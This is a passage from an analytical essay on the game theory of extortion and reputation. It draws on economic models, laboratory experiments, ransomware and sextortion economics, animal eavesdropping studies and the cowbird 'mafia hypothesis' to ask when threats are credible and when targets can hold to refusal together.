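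This depends on onlookers not knowing how many encounters there have been. If the twentieth target knows that Alice has threatened nineteen people but can find out what happened to only eighteen of them, the target has reason to suspect that she backed down once. Targets in the chain-store model know how many targets came before them, but victims of crime seldom do.

Pei shows that the result still holds if partners see only a summary of the record, and also if members can edit their records most of the time but not always. It can fail when members stay for an intermediate time and signals are accurate. In one such exception, members can only delete signals, and they lose less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. Newcomers then cooperate with established members, who have at least one good signal and defect against everyone. Newcomers accept this because they will become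 established members themselves. If members stay too long, there are too few newcomers to make the wait worthwhile.

An earlier version, Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), gives some evidence that real records are incomplete. It cites a finding that only 0.07 percent of eBay reviews are negative, although a survey found that far more customers were dissatisfied.

The players in this model know each other's motives, so no one can infer from a player's record that he is a committed type. Pei notes that he added doubt about motives in a 2023 paper about a long-lived player who can erase past actions. The result was also bad for reputation, because others learn about the player more slowly the longer he is expected to last.

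### Records that belong to a group

People may hear an accurate account of what happened without knowing who did it. A shopkeeper who sees a burned shop may not know which racketeer set the fire, and so may fear all of them a little more. Filipovich (2002), in *Free Riding and Incentives to Invest in the Reputation*, placed Kreps and Wilson's model in a setting like this. Two long-lived incumbents each face a new entrant in every period, matched at random. Entrants stay for one period and pass on what they saw to their successors, who cannot tell the incumbents apart.

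If the two entrants in each period share what they know, one incumbent can benefit from the other incumbent's fights without fighting. Filipovich found that for some payoffs neither incumbent builds a reputation, however many periods remain. In Kreps and Wilson's model, by contrast, a reputation is always worth building if the incumbent faces enough rivals in succession.

The free-riding may disappear if the incumbents know each other's types. In a two-period version where they do, the outcome differs only slightly from Kreps and Wilson's for a range of payoffs. Two racketeers who know each other well might therefore maintain a shared reputation that strangers would let decay.

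Targets may give in to a small demand even when they cannot tell which of several threateners is making it. Suppose they cannot tell Alice from the others, and she is the only one who ever presses the button. With one other threatener, the chance of harm after a refusal is 50 percent. If the harm would be a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $5,000, so targets have reason to pay a demand of $1,000 but not one of $6,000. With ten threateners in all, the chance falls to 10 percent, and targets have no reason to pay even $1,000. Alice also pays for every press, while the bluffers collect money because targets fear it, so she may stop pressing well before there are nine bluffers.

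### What onlookers think an outcome reveals

Onlookers who know exactly what happened and who did it may still explain it in a way that gives them no reason to change their behaviour. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that a tiny bias towards such explanations can remove everything a patient player gains from reputation.

His main example is a firm that sells to a long series of customers. In each period, the firm makes a good product or skimps, and the customer buys an expensive or a cheap version. The firm earns 2 if it makes a good product and the customer buys the expensive version. If it skimps, it earns 3 when the customer buys the expensive version and 1 when the customer buys the cheap one. Customers want the expensive version only if the firm makes a good product. They cannot see what the firm did in earlier periods, only whether the results were good. Suppose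 the results are good 90 percent of the time when the firm makes a good product and 50 percent of the time when it skimps.

If customers are certain that the firm is not a committed type, a patient firm can average at most 1.75 per period rather than 2, because customers sometimes have to punish it for bad luck. If they think there is even a small chance that it is committed to good products, standard theory guarantees a patient firm almost 2.

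Suppose customers believe that a committed firm would get good results 91 percent of the time instead of 90. An ordinary firm can't do better than 90 percent, so its record always looks slightly more like an ordinary firm making an effort than a committed one. Over time, customers stop believing it is committed. Vong proves that a patient firm can then earn at most 1.75 again. The same happens for any error of this kind, however small, if the firm is patient enough.

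This result depends heavily on the firm being patient enough. If the firm always makes good products, it typically takes about 7,800 results for a one-point error to cut the odds that the firm is committed by a factor of 100. If customers expected 99 percent, about 32 results would be enough. Vong holds the error fixed while the firm becomes more and more patient. If the error disappears first, the usual reputation result returns.

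For threats, the equivalent mistake is to overestimate how much evidence a truly ruthless threatener would leave. Suppose a pressed button makes the news 90 percent of the time, because some victims keep quiet, but people think a ruthless threatener would make the news 99 percent of the time. Alice could then press after every refusal and still come to look like someone who punishes only when it suits her. With twenty targets, an error of one percentage point would make almost no difference, but a much larger one could. People also need to see what happens after refusals to form this impression, and there are few refusals when most targets pay.

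The opposite mistake does not harm the firm. If customers thought a committed firm would get good results 85 percent of the time, the ordinary firm could match that by making good products seven times out of eight. A patient firm would then be sure of a payoff of about 2.1 per period, more than if customers had understood the results correctly. Vong shows that reputation survives whenever an ordinary player can produce the pattern that people expect of a committed one.

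Without a reputation for commitment, the firm in the example loses the guarantee of a higher payoff, but it can still earn 1.75 in some equilibria, compared with 1 when nobody trusts it. Milgrom and Roberts similarly found that threats can be credible without any doubt about the threatener's type if there is no last rival. Vong proves what would follow from a mistake of this kind, but does not measure how often people make it.

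The dispute over the reputations of states is also about whether one encounter changes what others expect. Schelling thought that if the United States gave way in one place, the Soviet Union would change what it expected elsewhere. Sceptics reply that governments judge a threat by the power and interests at stake in the present crisis, and explain an opponent's past conduct by the circumstances of the time. For example, if a government fought over a province with oil, its neighbours may conclude that it cares about oil, rather than that it would fight over any province.

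Evidence from past crises is hard to interpret because weak governments may both back down more often and attract more challenges, even if nobody learns from their concessions. A government also has more reason to fight the first separatist group when it faces several than when it faces only one. Fighting suggests that the government expects the other groups to be watching, but it does not show that they would have rebelled after a concession.

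### Animals that watch each other fight

Animals also watch and listen to each other's contests. According to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, researchers have seen this in species from Siamese fighting fish to nightingales. Wojas, Podkowa and Osiejuk (2018), in *A nocturnal rail with a simple territorial call eavesdrops on interactions*, tested it in corncrakes. They played recordings of two males calling at each other, then played one of the two inside a listening male's territory. The listeners often began responding to the distant aggressive exchanges, and they responded strongly to the later intruder. So overhearing a contest can affect a third party's behaviour, even in a bird whose calls are innate.

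Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, found that onlookers can increase fighting, even though watching lets them avoid dangerous opponents. He started from the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals compete for a prize. Hawks fight, doves give way, and when two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other is injured. He added eavesdroppers, who adjust their behaviour to what they have seen of an opponent's contests. Some eavesdropping is favoured whenever the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize.

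In a simple version, eavesdroppers fight opponents that lost their last contest and give way to those that won. Suppose the prize adds 1 to a contestant's payoff and losing a fight subtracts 2. The table compares the equilibrium with and without eavesdroppers.

| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 50% |
| Doves | 50% | 10% |
| Eavesdroppers | none | 40% |
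| Chance that an animal is willing to fight | 50% | 70% |
| Contests in which both fight | 25% | 44% |
| Average gain per contest | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Eavesdroppers do avoid some fights. Both animals fight in 44 percent of contests, compared with the 49 percent expected if animals willing to fight met at random. But there is much more aggression overall, so the number of fights still rises.

The number of hawks hasn't changed. The extra fights come from eavesdroppers, who have replaced most of the doves and attack recent losers. Some of these losers are hawks, and they fight back. The extra fights don't reduce the number of hawks because winning now brings them more than the prize. A hawk that has just won gains 1 from an eavesdropper without a fight, while one that has just lost has to fight and loses 0.5 on average. Since 40 percent of opponents are eavesdroppers, a win raises a hawk's expected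 payoff by 0.6 in the next contest alone.

*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* gives the same explanation and finds that eavesdropping generally increases both aggression and the number of fights. But if the interacting animals are close relatives, doves take over and there is no fighting. In the original game all animals are equally strong, so onlookers learn nothing about strength from a win. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt later developed a model in which fighting ability varies and onlookers can learn something about it from a contest.

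The effect on violence is very different in the line of twenty targets, where eighteen pay without Alice ever pressing the button. Her targets know how a refusal would end, so she doesn't have to demonstrate anything. Johnstone's animals know only how an opponent's previous contests went, so each has to keep winning to look dangerous. Threats in a large population could resemble either case, so an audience may make extortion more profitable by making it either less or more violent.

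### Whether people give way to aggressors

People who learn that someone is aggressive may give way or fight back. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize note that earlier laboratory experiments mostly found that aggression deters others, while observational research found that aggressive people are more often victims. They suggest that the difference depends on how easily a target can become more dangerous. In one of their examples, from Corsica in the 1850s, a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then with a knife. The larger man disarmed him both times, so the small man left, borrowed a rifle and shot him.

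In two experiments, students played 35 rounds of a game like Hawk–Dove for points. In each round, both players chose to challenge or defer. A player who challenged a deferring partner gained 50 points, and the partner gained nothing. If both deferred, each gained 15. If both challenged, they fought, and the winner gained 50 while the loser lost 100. Before each round, a student could spend points to improve their chance of winning a fight. The students thought they were playing against each other, but a computer controlled their partners. They saw whether each partner had challenged them the last time they met.

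The analysis covers 109 students in the first experiment and 83 in the second. The table shows how often they challenged a partner, depending on what the partner had done last time.

| Price of a better chance of winning | Partner had challenged | Partner had deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points (first experiment) | 46% | 58% |
| 25 points (first experiment) | 70% | 73% |
| 25 points (second experiment) | 55% | 60% |
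| 10 points (second experiment) | 70% | 85% |

Aggression deterred the students when the price of strength was high or low. At the middle price, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Benard and colleagues had predicted that aggression would provoke retaliation when strength was cheap, but they found the opposite at the lowest price. They think cheap strength mainly made students more willing to attack partners who seemed harmless.

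The deterrent effect was also small compared with the points at stake. Between equals, a student who challenged a partner certain to challenge back lost 25 points on average, while one who deferred lost nothing. Even a student who bought an advantage over a partner without one gained only 12.5 points before the payment, so buying it could be worthwhile only at the lowest price. Yet the students challenged aggressive partners between 46 and 70 percent of the time. Some may have wanted revenge, and others may have doubted that the partner would challenge again. A threatener therefore cannot assume that a frightening example will fully deter even the person who suffered it.

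The table covers what people learned from their own last meeting with a partner, which is better evidence than a rumour. Benard and colleagues report that Benard's earlier experiments also found that people defer to those with a reputation for aggression. The effect on onlookers probably varies in size, but some experimental evidence supports its direction.

### The two reputations of a ransomware gang

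Alice has to convince Bob that she will press the button if he refuses to pay. It is easy to convince him that she won't press it if he pays, because pressing costs her money. A ransomware gang can easily make its threat believable, because the files are already locked and will stay locked unless the gang unlocks them. It is harder for the gang to convince the victim that it will do so once paid.

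A victim who cares only about the average outcome should pay if

demand / harm < *a* − *b*,

where *a* is the chance of getting the files back after paying and *b* is the chance of getting them back after refusing. A gang that always destroys the files of victims who refuse, but returns files to only 60 percent of those who pay, can demand up to 60 percent of what the files are worth. So can a gang that always keeps its promises but destroys the files of only 60 percent of those who refuse. For a given victim, the two kinds of reputation are interchangeable.

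Ransomware gangs find it harder to earn trust than to make their threats credible. In *Ransomware Negotiation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measure trust in the gang separately from the credibility of its threats. After the victim pays or refuses, the gang chooses whether to release the files or delete them. Releasing them costs the gang something, while deleting them costs almost nothing. If the gang cannot earn trust, it has no reason to release the files even after payment. The victim foresees this and refuses to pay, and the gang deletes the files.

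If other potential victims won't learn what happened, a ransomware victim refuses to pay because he expects the harm either way, whereas Bob refuses because he doesn't believe that Alice will harm him.

If future victims hear how the gang behaves, both sides can do better. Suppose the gang demands $1,000 from each victim, and helping one recover the files costs it $100. Breaking its promise saves the gang $100, so it should keep the promise if breaking it would lose more than one tenth of a future payment. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the victim then pays and the gang releases the files, as long as the ransom is less than the files are worth and the victim can afford it. They add that Cartwright and colleagues also found, in an earlier model, that a criminal gains bargaining power from both the threat of irrational aggression and a credible commitment to return the files.

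During a negotiation, a gang's aim of getting money from the current victim can conflict with its aim of looking dangerous to later ones. A gang that rejects every counteroffer may look more dangerous, but it gets nothing from victims who can't afford the original demand. Accepting less from them is profitable but may encourage later victims to bargain harder.

An insurer or an online forum can track which ransomware gangs unlock victims' data after being paid. Zhang and colleagues count both as possible reputation systems. Such a record protects victims from paying gangs that would cheat, but it also makes victims readier to pay gangs that wouldn't. Gangs now often copy a victim's data before locking it and promise to delete the copy if paid. A record can't help much with that promise, because nobody outside the gang can check whether it was kept.

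Other criminals can exploit the trust that reliable gangs build. Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, modelled victims who cannot tell genuine ransomware from fake. The fake kind never returns the files, because its operators mainly want something else, such as the use of the victim's computer. One example is Reveton, a family of programs whose variants mined bitcoin on victims' machines and stole from their bitcoin wallets.

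If refusing means losing the files for certain, a victim should pay when the chance that the gang is genuine is above the demand-to-harm ratio. Victims would therefore keep paying until more than nine in ten attackers were fakes at a ratio of 0.1, or more than half at a ratio of 0.5. Fang and colleagues conclude that fake ransomware may be more common than people expect, because it can be very profitable. As with Filipovich's incumbents, members of a group can benefit from its reputation without having helped to build it.

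### Threats that need no reputation

Some extortionists operate without a reputation. In a mass sextortion email, an anonymous sender claims to have filmed the recipient through a webcam and demands money, usually in cryptocurrency, to keep the video private. Typically there is no video, so the sender couldn't carry out the threat.

A message like this can still make money because it is cheap to send. If a million emails cost $1,000 to send and each demands $500, two payments would cover the cost. By comparison, if Alice had to press her button after every refusal, she would need a one in three chance of payment to break even on each threat.

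Paying may also be reasonable for a few recipients. Someone who would lose $50,000 if such a film became public has a demand-to-harm ratio of 0.01, and should pay if there is more than a 1 percent chance that the film exists and that paying would keep it private. Among a million people, some will believe the chance is that high. Having many targets lets the sender find these people without knowing in advance who they are.

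The sender deals with each recipient in private and would rather they did not talk to each other, because anyone who learns that thousands of strangers received the same message can see that it is a bluff. A racketeer, by contrast, needs his targets to hear about each other.

A reputation for refusing doesn't protect a recipient from mass threats. Leaving one person off the list would save the sender only a tenth of a cent, so he has no reason to find out who has refused before.

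## Whether threateners and targets are separate groups

Someone who sends a million sextortion emails is unlikely to receive a demand from the people on his list, and shops and companies seldom extort the racketeers and ransomware gangs that threaten them. But the models in which extortion dies out in large populations assume that everyone belongs to one population, so extortioners meet each other more often as they spread. If threateners and targets form separate groups, a threatener meets only targets, however common threateners become.

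Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion fails in a large single population, but they expected it to do better between two populations, such as buyers and sellers or rulers and subjects. They also noticed that its success could undermine it, because partners who adapt to an extortion strategy end up cooperating in every round. Against such partners, an extortioner with χ = 2 earns 2.29 per round in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, while a player who always defects earns 3. Extortioners are therefore likely to become defectors, which leaves their partners no reason to keep cooperating.

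### Why the slower side can win

A population that evolves slowly enough can keep its extortion strategy. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with its own group of 25 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). Each host played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its symbionts. At the start of the simulation, all hosts and symbionts cooperated unconditionally. In both populations, individuals that earned more left more offspring, whose strategies sometimes differed slightly from their parents'.

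When the two sides evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting and neither extorted the other. In a second run, the symbionts evolved 500 times as fast as the hosts. The symbionts gained at first, because they could cut back their cooperation before the hosts reacted. But in the long run, the hosts came to use extortion strategies and took more than 90 percent of the surplus.

A share of 90 percent corresponds to a χ of 9. At that value, if the symbionts cooperate in every round, the host earns about 2.57 per round and each symbiont about 0.29. Each would earn 2 if both always cooperated.

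The side that evolves more slowly wins because the faster side adapts to it. Suppose one host gives back a little less than its neighbours but still rewards cooperation. Its symbionts go through many generations while it stays the same, so they come to cooperate fully, and the host does well. A host that always defects soon has symbionts that defect too. If both sides evolve at the same speed, a defecting host reproduces before its symbionts can respond, so defecting benefits the host and spreads.

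Biologists call this the Red King effect. The name plays on the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that a species must keep evolving just to keep up with others. Slow change works as a commitment here, much as giving up the option to yield helps a player in Slantchev's crisis game.

The figure of 90 percent comes from a single run with one large difference in speed, which Hilbe and colleagues describe as typical. The model also gives each host its own symbionts, so a host that teaches them to cooperate collects most of the benefit. A racketeer who controls one street is in a similar position, but a ransomware gang isn't, because the victims it teaches to pay may pay a rival next time.

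The effect can favour targets as well as threateners. Criminals can often change their methods faster than companies change their policies, which would make the targets the slower side. If a company refuses every demand for years, criminals who learn from experience should stop threatening it. But they have to learn that this particular company refuses, not just that some companies do.

### Recognising those who refuse

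A small model with Alice's prices, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows how much this matters. Threateners and targets form two large, separate groups and meet at random. Every threatener demands $1,000 and is committed to carrying out the threat if refused. Some targets always pay and others always refuse. Within each group, people copy those who do better.

If threateners cannot recognise refusers in advance, a target who pays loses $1,000 in each encounter and one who refuses loses $10,000. Paying is therefore better for each target, whatever share of targets refuse. If more than two thirds refused, threateners would lose money on average and might give up. But payers would benefit from that as much as refusers, without having taken the $10,000 losses.

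Now suppose threateners can sometimes recognise refusers, and leave alone the ones they recognise. If they recognise 80 percent of refusers, a refuser loses $2,000 per encounter on average, which is worse than paying. Refusing does better once they recognise more than 90 percent. In general, the share recognised has to exceed one minus the ratio of the demand to the harm, so a demand of $5,000 would lower the threshold to 50 percent.

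A threatener who recognises a refuser saves the $500 it costs to press the button. But if only one target in a hundred refuses, even perfect recognition saves just $5 per encounter on average, so a threatener won't check if it costs more than that. The first few refusers are therefore likely to suffer the full harm. A cheap signal such as a sign in the window would not help them for long, since payers could put up the same sign.

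Bluffers can also make refusal worthwhile, as they did in the population where everyone threatens everyone else. While every target pays, the bluffers' share of threateners can drift upwards, and once it exceeds 90 percent, targets do better by refusing even if threateners can't recognise refusers. Fewer bluffers are needed if the other threateners can recognise refusers. For example, if half of the threateners are bluffers, targets do better by refusing once the other half recognise more than 80 percent of refusers.

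If bluffing spreads only by chance, one bluffer's behavior has about a 1 in 9 chance of spreading to 90 percent of a group of ten threateners, and about a 1 in 900 chance in a group of a thousand. But a larger group also has more people who might try bluffing, so its size protects committed threateners less than one would expect from these odds alone.

Even a few refusals would speed up this process. If 1 percent of targets refuse without being recognised, a bluffer earns $5 more per encounter than a committed threatener, so bluffing spreads. Once bluffers pass 90 percent, refusal spreads too, which increases the bluffers' advantage. In the end every target refuses and threats earn nothing.

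Committed threateners can avoid being harmed by bluffers only if targets learn to tell the two apart, as they do in the chain-store model. Without reputations, a separate group of threateners avoids the losses that extortioners inflict on each other, but its bluffers can still harm its committed members.

### Taking turns as threatener and target

Threats of this kind can last even if threateners and targets are not separate groups. In the population described earlier, where everyone threatens everyone else, the payments cancel out. The result is similar if a coin toss decides which of the two people has the button in each encounter. The table shows what different people would earn under this rule in a population where everyone else threatens, presses the button if refused, and pays when threatened.

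| Behaviour | Average gain or loss per encounter |
|---|---|
| Threatens, presses if refused, and pays | $0 |
| Threatens, never presses, and pays | $0 |
| Never threatens, but pays | −$500 |
| Threatens and presses, but refuses to pay | −$4,500 |
| Never threatens and refuses to pay | −$5,000 |

Only bluffers do as well as the majority, so bluffing is again the weak point of these threats. Mixing the roles does not otherwise weaken them, although it does weaken extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

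Peaceful people, who never threaten and never pay, would struggle to spread even if payments were wasteful. Suppose each $1,000 payment were worth only $500 to the person receiving it. The majority would then lose an average of $250 per encounter. Peaceful people would lose nothing among themselves, but they would do better than the majority only if more than 95 percent of their encounters were with each other.

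Taking turns as threatener and target may matter more to people who think ahead. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann argues that extortion does more harm than good overall, so people who don't know whether they will make threats or receive them have reason to support measures against it. If one encounter in a hundred ended with a pressed button, threats would destroy $105 per encounter on average, and both sides would share that loss. Someone confident of always being the threatener would have no such reason. Baumann adds that people may refrain from extortion if they think that deciding to extort makes it more likely that others who reason as they do will extort them.

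### Cowbirds and their hosts

Some birds may be a natural example of threats between separate groups. Brood parasites, such as cuckoos and cowbirds, lay their eggs in the nests of other species and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that hosts accept these eggs because the parasites destroy the nests of those that reject them, an idea biologists call the mafia hypothesis.

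In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) tested this on brown-headed cowbirds and prothonotary warblers in the swamp forests of southern Illinois. The warblers nested in boxes on greased poles, which kept out almost all other predators. Warblers normally accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs themselves. A narrower entrance hole let the warblers in but kept the cowbirds out.

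| Treatment of the nest | Nests | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed the cowbird eggs, and cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| Cowbirds had laid no eggs but could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Researchers left the cowbird eggs, and cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Researchers removed the cowbird eggs, then shut cowbirds out | 16 | 0% |
| Researchers shut cowbirds out from the start | 16 | 0% |

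The last two rows are good evidence that cowbirds did the damage. The damage seems to have depended on whether the cowbirds could still use the warblers. Cowbirds destroyed none of the 17 accessible nests that warblers started after the cowbirds had stopped laying for the year.

The second row shows that not all of the destruction was retaliation. A cowbird that finds a nest too late to lay in it may destroy the eggs to make the host start again, which biologists call farming. A nest from which the researchers had removed the cowbird eggs could look to a cowbird like one it had found too late. But farming alone should have destroyed the same share of nests in the first two rows, so the difference between 56 and 20 percent suggests that cowbirds also retaliate.

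A cowbird can gain directly from destroying a nest, whereas Alice only loses by pressing the button. Hoover and Robinson traced 20 warblers that nested again after losing their eggs, and cowbirds laid in 85 percent of the new nests, compared with 36 percent of other nests from the same period. A cowbird that can use the next nest has a reason to destroy the present one even if no other bird learns from it. This makes the threat easier to explain than most, but a weaker example of how an audience or a reputation makes threats credible.

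### How retaliation could evolve

Retaliation cannot recover an egg that a host has already thrown out, so critics of the mafia hypothesis argued that it would waste the parasite's effort. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, answered that retaliation can benefit the parasite if hosts can change their behaviour from one nest to the next.

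In the simpler model, a retaliating parasite destroys the nest of any host that rejects its egg and then lays in the replacement nest, while an ordinary parasite moves on to another host. In the numerical example, ordinary parasites lay 20 eggs per season and retaliators lay 18, because retaliation takes effort. The table shows how many eggs hosts would accept from each parasite.

| What all the hosts do | Ordinary parasite | Retaliator |
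|---|---|---|
| Accept the first egg | 20 | 18 |
| Reject the first egg, but accept after losing a nest | 0 | 9 |
| Always reject | 0 | 0 |

Retaliators do better than ordinary parasites only against hosts in the middle row, which adjust by giving in after a first loss. The ability to adjust therefore makes hosts as a group easier to coerce. Each host is still better off with it, because a host that gives in can still raise a brood, while one that always rejects loses nest after nest to a retaliator.

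Hosts in the model face much the same choice as Bob. The demand is the loss from raising the parasite's chick, and the harm from refusing is the loss from producing a new clutch plus the loss from raising the chick the host will then accept anyway. In the example, a new clutch and a parasite's chick cause equal losses, so the ratio of demand to harm is one half, and accepting the first egg is better if more than half of visiting parasites are retaliators.

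The proportions of retaliators and accepting hosts never settle. While retaliators are rare, hosts do better by rejecting the first egg, which favors retaliation. As retaliators spread, more hosts accept the first egg. When more than about 68 percent do so, ordinary parasites produce more young than retaliators, and retaliation declines until hosts again do better by rejecting. A balance point exists, but any small disturbance leads to larger and larger swings around it.

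Retaliators become less common when nearly every host accepts, because the threat lowers their payoff even though they seldom need to carry it out. Committed threateners in the model with Alice's prices are a little safer, because their commitment doesn't lower their payoff until somebody refuses. Until then, bluffers can gain on them only by chance.

Abou Chakra and colleagues also simulated 50 parasites and 1,000 hosts with many more strategies, and again found cycles. Parasites that punished without returning to lay stayed rare, as did those that returned without punishing. When replacing a clutch was harder on hosts, there were fewer retaliators, because more hosts gave in before being punished. Few parasites may therefore be prepared to carry out the threat that hosts fear most.

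Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, added farming parasites. Farmers destroy nests before laying, whatever the host has done, so accepting their eggs does not protect a host's nest. Acceptance protects the nest only from parasites that retaliate against rejection. But hosts also accept eggs without retaliators if recognising and removing an egg harms them more than raising the chick does. So acceptance in the wild does not by itself show that hosts are yielding to a threat.

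### Doubts about the evidence from birds

In *Mafia or Farmer?*, Hauber (2014) used a rival model and came to the opposite conclusion about hosts. In this model, hosts always do better if they reject the parasite's egg, even if parasites retaliate. A host that loses its nest always builds another without penalty, and parasites are no more likely to find the second nest than the first, so losing a nest gives the host another chance to escape. Abou Chakra and colleagues objected that retaliation works only if the parasite is likely to return to the same host, and the 85 percent figure from Illinois supports their objection.

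It is harder to tell how much rejecting cowbird eggs reduces a pair's total young if the pair can nest again. Hoover and Robinson found that when cowbirds could enter the nests, those with their cowbird eggs removed produced 60 percent fewer young warblers than those that kept the eggs. But they counted only one nest per pair. Suppose every pair that lost a nest built another, accepted any cowbird eggs, and raised as many young in it as the average accepting pair did in its first nest. For every 100 young that accepting pairs raised in their first nests, they would then raise about 106 in total, and the same number of rejecting pairs would raise about 96. The gap would shrink from 60 percent to about 9 percent. It could be larger than 9 percent if late nests do worse, or if pairs whose first brood survived had time for another.

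The experiment also tested only half of the hypothesis. It shows that cowbirds punish the loss of their eggs, but not that hosts accept the eggs because of the punishment. The warblers already accepted cowbird eggs and had not rejected any. Abou Chakra and colleagues cite a study of magpies, hosts of the great spotted cuckoo, as evidence that some hosts change their behaviour after a parasite destroys their nest.

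Evidence from another cowbird host does not fit the hypothesis. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, used records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia. Researchers there had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. The nests from which they removed eggs were more successful than the 46, and about as successful as 1,539 nests in which cowbirds had not laid.

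Retaliation would have had little effect on these juncos in any case. Only 5 of the 46 nests where the cowbird eggs stayed produced any young juncos, so a host that met the demand and accepted the eggs lost almost as much as one whose nest a cowbird destroyed. Cowbirds had also reached the area only in the 1960s. The researchers did not choose at random which nests to remove cowbird eggs from, so the comparison is weaker than the one in Illinois, but it suggests that not all cowbirds retaliate.

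Farming may account for many of the nests that parasites destroy. For *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo* (2026), Pang, Zhang and colleagues filmed cuckoos in south-western China taking chicks out of two nests. One chick crawled back and survived, while the three from the other nest probably died. Neither nest had contained a cuckoo egg, so the cuckoos could not have been punishing the hosts for rejecting one.

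The Illinois experiment is strong evidence that some cowbirds retaliate. The case that retaliation explains why hosts accept foreign eggs is much weaker, because it depends on how much hosts lose by nesting again and how many of their own young survive if they accept the eggs.

### People with fixed roles and unequal power

Experiments can give people fixed roles too. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier "extortion game" in which one player in each pair could demand money from the other in every round and punish a refusal. In theory, nobody should have punished or paid, but the players making demands punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of their partners complied. Because the same pairs met repeatedly, the result is better evidence about lasting relationships than about large groups.

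Extortion may also work better when targets can see how an extortioner behaves. D'Arcangelo and colleagues studied a game in which the second player chose how likely they were to cooperate. Extortionate second players who cooperated often enough (at least 50 or 75 percent of the time, depending on the version of the game) got more cooperation when their partners could see this probability than when they saw only the outcome. A target may be more willing to accept an unfair share if it knows it will get something.

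*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, by Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, tested whether fixed roles are enough to produce extortion. It used 167 students and the same payoffs as the 2014 experiment in Kiel and Hamburg, where Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski found that people resisted extortion by a computer program. In each group, one player played separate games with two others for 60 rounds. Some groups also had a spare player, who earned nothing while waiting. In those groups, the player with two partners could swap one of them for the spare after every ten rounds.

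| | No replacement | Replacement allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 17 | 29 |
| Powerful players who used extortion | 1 | 13 |
| Powerful player's earnings per game | 20.7 cents | 24.3 cents |
| Partners' earnings per game | 18.8 cents | 19.4 cents |

The researchers counted powerful players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners and if a partner who cooperated more also earned more. In the groups with replacement, extortioners cooperated in 37 percent of rounds and their partners in 59 percent. Partners who resisted risked being replaced. Powerful players replaced partners who cooperated half of the time or less in 51 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for more cooperative ones. The least cooperative partner of an extortioner earned €4.59 over the whole game, compared with €7.53 for the least cooperative partner of other powerful players.

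Roles were fixed in both versions, but extortion was common only when the powerful player could replace a partner. So separating threateners from targets does not by itself produce extortion. The powerful player lost nothing by replacing someone, so the threat avoided the credibility problem that Alice has with her button. The possibility of replacement also made the partners compete for two places, and everyone in the group could see who lost one, so we can't separate the effect of the threat from the effects of the competition and the audience.

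The higher earnings of extortioners are also weaker evidence than the effect of allowing replacement, because players chose whether to extort, and those who did may have had more compliant partners to begin with. Of the 29 players who could replace their partners, 16 did not extort, although many of them could probably have earned more by doing so.

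## Whether many targets can hold to refusal together

In the experiment with unequal power, the powerful player could replace only one partner at a time. If both partners had held out for an equal split, at most one would have lost a place. But each had a reason to let the other resist instead. Targets of extortion often have the same problem, because a refusal may discourage threats against all of them, while the person who refuses suffers the harm alone.

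### Refusing on behalf of others

When Bob was the only target, refusing Alice cost him $9,000 more than paying and was worthwhile if it deterred more than nine later threats. Now suppose later threats fall at random on *m* targets, including Bob. Each deterred threat still saves someone $1,000, but the chance that it saves Bob is only 1/*m*. He comes out ahead on average only if his refusal deters more than 9*m* threats.

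| Number of targets | Threats Bob must deter to break even himself | Threats he must deter for the group to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 20 | 180 | 9 |
| 100 | 900 | 9 |

Suppose there are twenty targets and one refusal would deter thirty threats. If Bob refuses, the group saves $30,000 and loses $9,000. Bob bears the whole loss but gets only $1,500 of the saving, so refusing leaves him $7,500 worse off than paying. He therefore pays, as would any of the others in his place.

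Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good. Everyone benefits from them, even people who contribute nothing, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. He expects the most vulnerable to contribute most because they have the most to gain. In Bob's case, a target that receives half of all threats needs to deter only eighteen, while one that receives 1 percent of them needs to deter 900. If anyone refuses in order to deter threats, it will probably be a government or a very large company.

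Free-riding can also work against the threatener. Baumann imagines that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If she demands money from all ten, each would like the others to pay. Anyone who pays may lose the money for nothing, because Alice might press the button anyway if the rest refuse. The incentive is reversed for Bob's neighbours, who would like others to do the refusing because the harm falls only on whoever refuses. Baumann isn't confident that splitting up would protect anyone, because Alice could threaten the ten one by one if they don't act together.

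### A threatener who cannot punish everyone

So far Alice has been able to press her button on every target who refuses. Real threateners usually have limits, since a racketeer who burned down a whole street would attract the police and have nobody left to pay him.

Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of twenty people. She can press the button only once, and is committed to using it against one refuser chosen at random. Someone who refuses alone is certain to lose $10,000. If all twenty refuse, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being harmed, for an average loss of $500. Refusing is better than paying as long as more than ten people refuse, counting oneself. Each person only has to be confident that enough others will refuse, and doesn't need to care about later threats or about the group.

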